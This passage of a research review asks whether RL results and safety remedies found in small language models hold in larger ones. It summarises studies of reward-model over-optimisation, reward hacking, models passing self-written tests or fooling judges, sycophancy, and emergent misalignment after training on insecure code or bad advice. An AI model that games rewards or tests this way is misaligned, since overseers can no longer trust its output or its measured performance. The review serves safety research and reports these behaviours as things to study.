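Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 16.5 points come from finishing more answers, or (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.55, and 3 points come from getting more of the finished answers right, or 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.5).

In Yang's results, finishing answers within the token limit accounted for 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Much of this gain disappeared when the starting models had a higher limit. On problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the starting models' average score from 44% to 80%, higher than the 68% that the RL models scored at 4,000.

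For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished nearly all its physics answers within the limit used in RL training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more answers added only 0.2 points. Reach added an average of 0.3 points across the 20 models and never more than 2.1 on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. Only about five still counted as new after more sampling or a close reading of the solutions.

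A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so eight failures are weak evidence that the starting model can't solve it. This test tends to overstate reach, which makes the low reach more convincing. Yang's main physics set left out problems that another 8B model never solved, which limits how much reach it could show, but reach was also small on 671 unfiltered problems.

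The results include ProRL v2, a later version of the model behind the main reply to Yue and colleagues. At its training limit of about 8,000 tokens, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers within the limit. This does not rule out new abilities in subjects that Yang did not test. The starting models had also been trained on larger models' solutions, so they may have had less left to learn than a plain base model.

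Scale is the larger gap in the evidence. Eighteen of Yang's 20 models have at most 7 billion parameters. Pass@1,024 also fell in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' 14B run, so the pattern is not limited to the smallest models, but that run was also short. Lambert points out in Interconnects that academic RL projects use far less compute than the leading laboratories do. He quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who notes that RL taught DeepMind's Go and chess programs to play better than any human, and sees nothing in the method that prevents language models from gaining new knowledge.

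The type of reward may matter as much as scale. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation. With a reward only for the exact words, a 7B model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so, but a 1.7B model that started at 0.5% never did. They found that RL with partial credit for coming close can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows at first. They also used partial credit on a competition problem, rewarding five intermediate results that they had to know in advance. Their experiments don't show how to get such detailed rewards for problems that no one has solved.

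### Which checks would have exposed the local results?

Shao and colleagues recommend testing RL methods on a second model family. Random rewards and one-problem training did not raise Llama's maths score, so testing on Llama would have cast doubt on both. It would not have exposed the limits of test-time RL or of learning from wrong answers alone, because both raised Llama's maths score. The check is still worthwhile, and some findings partly carry over to a second family. For example, Tan and colleagues' scaling formula fitted both Qwen and Llama, but with different constants.

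A finding can also hold on an uncontaminated test without being general. Random rewards failed on generated arithmetic but worked on Operation, though Qwen had memorised neither. A team that chose Operation as its clean test would have wrongly concluded that the effect was general.

The most revealing check used the SynLogic puzzles, a task outside Qwen's strengths. Qwen scored more than 30 points lower with random rewards, or with any of the three other methods, than with ordinary RL. If ordinary RL had failed too, the results might only have shown that the puzzles were too hard. A team can look for such a task by measuring the base model's pass@k before training, then confirm with one ordinary RL run that the model can learn it.

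Two more controls would help interpret a gain on the original task. A run with random rewards shows how much of the gain occurs without information about correct answers. Testing the base model with several prompts, and with a token limit at least as high as in RL training, shows how much of the gain is possible without training. Wu, Wang and colleagues did their comparisons on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so a team could run these checks before paying for a larger run.

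## Do unwanted behaviours and their remedies carry over from small models to large ones?

RL can raise a model's reward while making its answers worse. Developers would like to discover this on a small model, but they then need to know whether a larger model develops the same fault, whether it does so at the same point in training, and whether the same remedy works. A larger model may develop the fault after a third as much training, so a stopping point chosen on the small model would come too late.

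### Over-optimising a learned reward

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model to score answers, using pairs in which people have chosen the answer they prefer. RL then trains the language model to raise that score. Because the reward model is imperfect, enough of this training eventually lowers the quality people care about. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

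Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human judgements. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised against a small reward model and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain R in the gold score was

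R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for RL

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how fast the harm builds up. The RL formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The table uses invented values of β, with α equal to 1.

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak |
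|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.35 | 41 | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 |

In the RL experiments, one value of α fitted every size of reward model, while β changed smoothly with the logarithm of size. A researcher could therefore estimate β from small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one. The prediction would be fairly reliable for the gain but not for the stopping point, because an error of 0.05 in β can more than double the KL divergence at the peak.

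Gao and colleagues made one real forecast. They chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters were too small to be useful, since they performed near chance and did not follow the trend.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO, which has no separate reward model, when used to relate d to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not show that the RL formula is the correct one. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as answer length, so padding seen in a small model may be less severe in a large one.

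Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m random answers is about σ√(2 log m) above average, so the data cannot support a larger gain than that, however far the model moves. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70B gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 97 to 99% of the variance.

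Under this rule, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the possible gain by only about 25%. The rule also implies that a KL limit from a small experiment is too strict for a training run with much more preference data. But Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting the answers of one 4B model, so the rule still needs to be tested on RL training of larger models.

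### Does a larger model over-optimise sooner?

Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the model being optimised, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from a better position and gained less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests that a KL limit chosen on the small model would also suit the large one.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that model size made a large difference when they counted training steps instead. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using DPO on freshly written pairs. A judge model chose the better story in each pair, either directly or after reasoning about it, and a separate 32B evaluator gave the gold ratings. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B writer's gold rating peaked around step 130 and the 4B writer's around step 320. The 0.6B and 1.7B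 writers peaked near the end of the 460 steps.

The two findings are compatible if a larger model reaches the same KL distance in fewer steps, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish why the larger models peaked sooner. Gao and colleagues' formulas, like Cui and colleagues' entropy law, contain no measure of time. A KL limit is therefore more likely to carry over than a number of steps.

The choice of judge also depended on the writer's size. The table shows the direct judge's lead over the reasoning judge in peak gold Elo, with both judges at 4B parameters.

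| Writer | Lead of the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

A team that tested only the 0.6B writer would have seen no clear difference. Testing only the judges would have been worse, because the reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later one with 82.3%.

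These rankings come from a gold evaluator that answers directly and belongs to the same model family. When a different Qwen3 judge compared 80 pairs of stories from 4B writers, the writers trained by direct judges won only 42. The advantage of direct judges may therefore come partly from preferences they share with the gold evaluator.

A bigger reward model is not always harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the reward model. A 20B model did worse than 3B and 8B models from another family on most types of exploit. Gao and colleagues found that reward models improved smoothly with size, but their models shared an architecture and training data.

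### Reward hacking at different sizes

Reward hacking occurs when a model gains reward without doing the task. A model can do this by over-optimising a learned score, or by exploiting a fixed rule or a test program. Studies that vary model size have produced conflicting results on whether larger models hack less.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. With this reward, a 235B judge classed 42.6% of the 2B model's responses as hacks, compared with 33.2% at 4B, 19.1% at 8B and 18.3% at 32B. The rate more than halved from 2B to 8B but barely fell from 8B to 32B, so extending the early trend would have greatly underestimated hacking at 32B. At that size, 54.9% of responses were still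 worse than those from before RL.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward hacking did not lessen with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the model's newly earned credit that three stronger judges all rejected. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at 7B, 14B and 32B alike.

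The two studies used different tasks and measures. Yao and colleagues counted hacks among all responses, while Mahmoud and colleagues counted them among new gains. A larger model could produce fewer hacks in total while the same share of its new reward still came from hacks.

Difficulty may matter as well, since the same problems are easier for a larger model. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests five frontier models on text-based games, most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. Larger models could therefore look safer on the proxy's problems than on the harder ones that developers would give them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found the opposite pattern. After RL, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters hacked 10 to 14% of their passing solutions on LeetCode programming problems, a smaller share than on an easier benchmark. The paper attributes this to hacks being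 more difficult to carry out on harder problems.

The ranking of RL methods also changed with model size. Yao and colleagues gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, then compared GRPO, DAPO and RLOO (which scores each rollout against the average of the others). GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48 and 53% across sizes, and RLOO's stayed at 67 to 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. A team that tested at 2B would have rejected DAPO, which had the lowest rate at 8B, although GRPO would have been a safe choice at either size.

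### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict, before training a larger model, when it would start reward hacking. Their main experiments used 992 programming problems. The prompt mentions a test function but does not show it, so the model can write its own version that is easy to pass and get full reward. They define the start of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

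Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probability that a rollout on each problem will be correct, a hack or something else, without modelling the network's weights. At each simulated step it draws rollouts from these probabilities, scores them as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities. A hack on one problem can also make hacks on other problems more likely, by amounts estimated from real runs. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B Qwen3 model, then simulated eight recipes for the 4B version 100 times each.

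The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation across recipes was 0.85. Real runs vary so much that the medians of two groups of five runs with the same recipe differed by 23.5%. The 11.3% figure slightly understates the prediction error because it includes one recipe, with a lower learning rate, whose error is exactly zero. Probably none of that recipe's runs reached the threshold, in which case the paper counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

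The forecast still needs the target model, because the simulator starts from that model's behaviour before RL. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem, or about a million in total. An average 4B run lasted 193 steps, or about 49,000 rollouts at the standard 256 per step. Sampling takes less compute than training, and one set of samples can be reused for every recipe, so the method is worthwhile mainly when a team wants to compare many recipes.

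The share of hacks before training did not by itself predict the onset of hacking, since some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the threshold. Hacking began earlier with larger groups of rollouts, and also when problems were ordered from easy to hard. A team that adopts larger groups to improve the pass rate could therefore see hacking sooner. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four other problem orders, which in real runs delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

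Dataset size also affects when reward hacking appears. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a judge model supplies the reward, training on a random fifth of the problems sped up the whole course of training, so the model also learned to fool the judge sooner. A pilot run with less data can therefore show hacking earlier than the full run would. *SimHack* avoids this problem by using the same problem set at both model sizes, but it tests only one model family and less than a sevenfold increase in parameters.

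### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly bad behaviour that results from narrow bad training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. They also produced it by using RL to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers.

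The behaviour can also occur in very small models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in 2025 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. It is much harder to predict how often the behaviour will occur at one model size from results at another.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. One copy of each model was trained on insecure code and another on secure code, and both then completed 240 neutral sentence openings. A judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The misalignment effect replicated in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds. Larger models tended to have a larger gap between the two copies' scores (correlation 0.67).

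The training data can matter more than the model's size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. If an 8B model stays well behaved after training on insecure code, that is therefore weak evidence that larger models would, or that the same model would after training on other data. The correlation for insecure code also depends on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

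Schreiber and Goldstein also review earlier results on smaller models. Dickson and colleagues found that misalignment fell slightly as model size increased from 1B to 32B parameters, though the trend was not statistically significant. Chua and colleagues, using medical data, found misalignment rates of 0 to 9% in Qwen3-8B and about 42% in Qwen3-32B.

Even among models of similar size, the model family and the dataset affect how often training on bad advice leads to misaligned answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports six models, made by training Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three kinds of bad advice, each mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat data. The Qwen model trained on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, and the other five almost never did.

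Small models also tend to make measurement harder, because fine-tuning can damage their ability to give coherent answers. Suppose a small model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are coherent and 10 of those are harmful, while a large model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 15 are harmful. The small model's rate of harmful answers is higher if we count only coherent answers (20% versus 15%), but lower if we count all answers (10% versus 15%).

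*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate these effects. It measures coherence, refusals and general ability alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. It leaves out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data because, for example, bad medical advice from a model trained to give it is not emergent misalignment. Across eight open models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often misbehaved in different ways, so equal rates at two sizes do not show that the same behaviour carried over.

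### Stopping early and retraining

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, which suggests stopping training in between. The table shows the last checkpoint without significant misalignment in runs of about 40 steps, with a checkpoint for each seed where both seeds showed the effect.

| Model | Parameters | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
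|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 36 | 99% |

The remedy worked at every size, but the right stopping point differed between models. Step 32, the stopping point for the 30B model, would have been 24 steps too late for DeepSeek-V3.1. Size alone does not explain the timing, since the base version of DeepSeek stayed safe the longest. Each model also had its own learning rate, which could account for part of the difference. A team would therefore have to test checkpoints of the target model to find its stopping point.

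Early stopping failed on medical advice, where misalignment appeared before any model had learned 90% of the task. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4o's checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance, though they tried only one reduced rate.

Another remedy is to retrain the misaligned model on good examples. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw something similar in Qwen2.5-14B. About 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to restore the model, and it stayed well behaved even when they trained it on bad advice again.

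But the sound answers in their dataset were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, training on bad advice did make the restored model misaligned again. A remedy can therefore appear to work, or to last, because of a superficial difference between two datasets, and a trial on a larger model with the same datasets would repeat the mistake. This does not refute the GPT-4o result, which came from different data.

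### A remedy that reversed at 70B

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested methods that train a model to agree with itself. In one, the model writes several answers and is trained on the one it is most confident in. In another, it revises its own draft and is trained on the revision. They first fine-tuned open models to have specific faults, then measured whether consistency training made each fault better or worse.

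Across the methods that generate new training answers in this way, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, fell in only 25%. When Africa and Mani repeated these methods on two 70B Llama models, emergent misalignment disappeared, but reward hacking, which had usually fallen in smaller models, increased.

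The paper describes its 70B results as exploratory. The smaller models had five seeds each and the 70B models only one, so there are about ten 70B runs per fault across all methods and both models. The reversal could be noise, but it is still a good reason to test a remedy at full size before relying on it.

It is also uncertain what produced the benefit in the small models. Training them on a single answer of their own, with no selection or revision, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but left it almost unchanged in the instruct versions.

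### Improving the reward

The evidence for changing the reward is more consistent across model sizes. Yao and colleagues tried a second reward that also checks for keywords from a reference answer. It cut the hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5% at 2B and from 18.3% to 11.9% at 32B. Average quality was also higher than before RL at all four sizes, although the gain at 8B was close to zero.

Adding checks did not always reduce hacking. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword test for whether the response described the image, the 2B model's hacking rate rose slightly, to 27.7%. The model could earn the bonus by naming objects without using what the image showed. On a separate task about charts, hacking fell when a vision model checked whether the response described the image by assessing its meaning rather than matching keywords.

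When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of undeserved new credit in medicine stayed between 15 and 21%, with no upward trend. They used the stronger checker only with the 7B model, and their 14B and 32B runs used only the weak one, so the size of the benefit for larger models is unknown. Even with the stronger checker, judges who did not see the list of criteria preferred the model from before RL. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, faults that the criteria did not penalise.

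### Testing how training generalises

The remedies above depend on how a model applies its training to new situations. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using 69 shifts between training and test data. They trained LLaMA models to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on a different kind of instruction. For example, a 30B model trained on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Models with 3 to 13 billion parameters showed much the same pattern of generalisation as the 30B model, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95.

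Clymer and colleagues' examples concern changes of data, but *SimHack* tests a change of model size. It uses 0.6B runs to rank recipes for a 4B model by when one fault takes over. Such a ranking helps a team decide which recipes need the most attention on the large model. It is less useful for a fault that the small model hardly ever shows. If insecure code leaves an 8B model's behaviour almost unchanged under every recipe, the small differences between recipes are mostly noise, and ranking them would not show which recipe would be safest at 671B.
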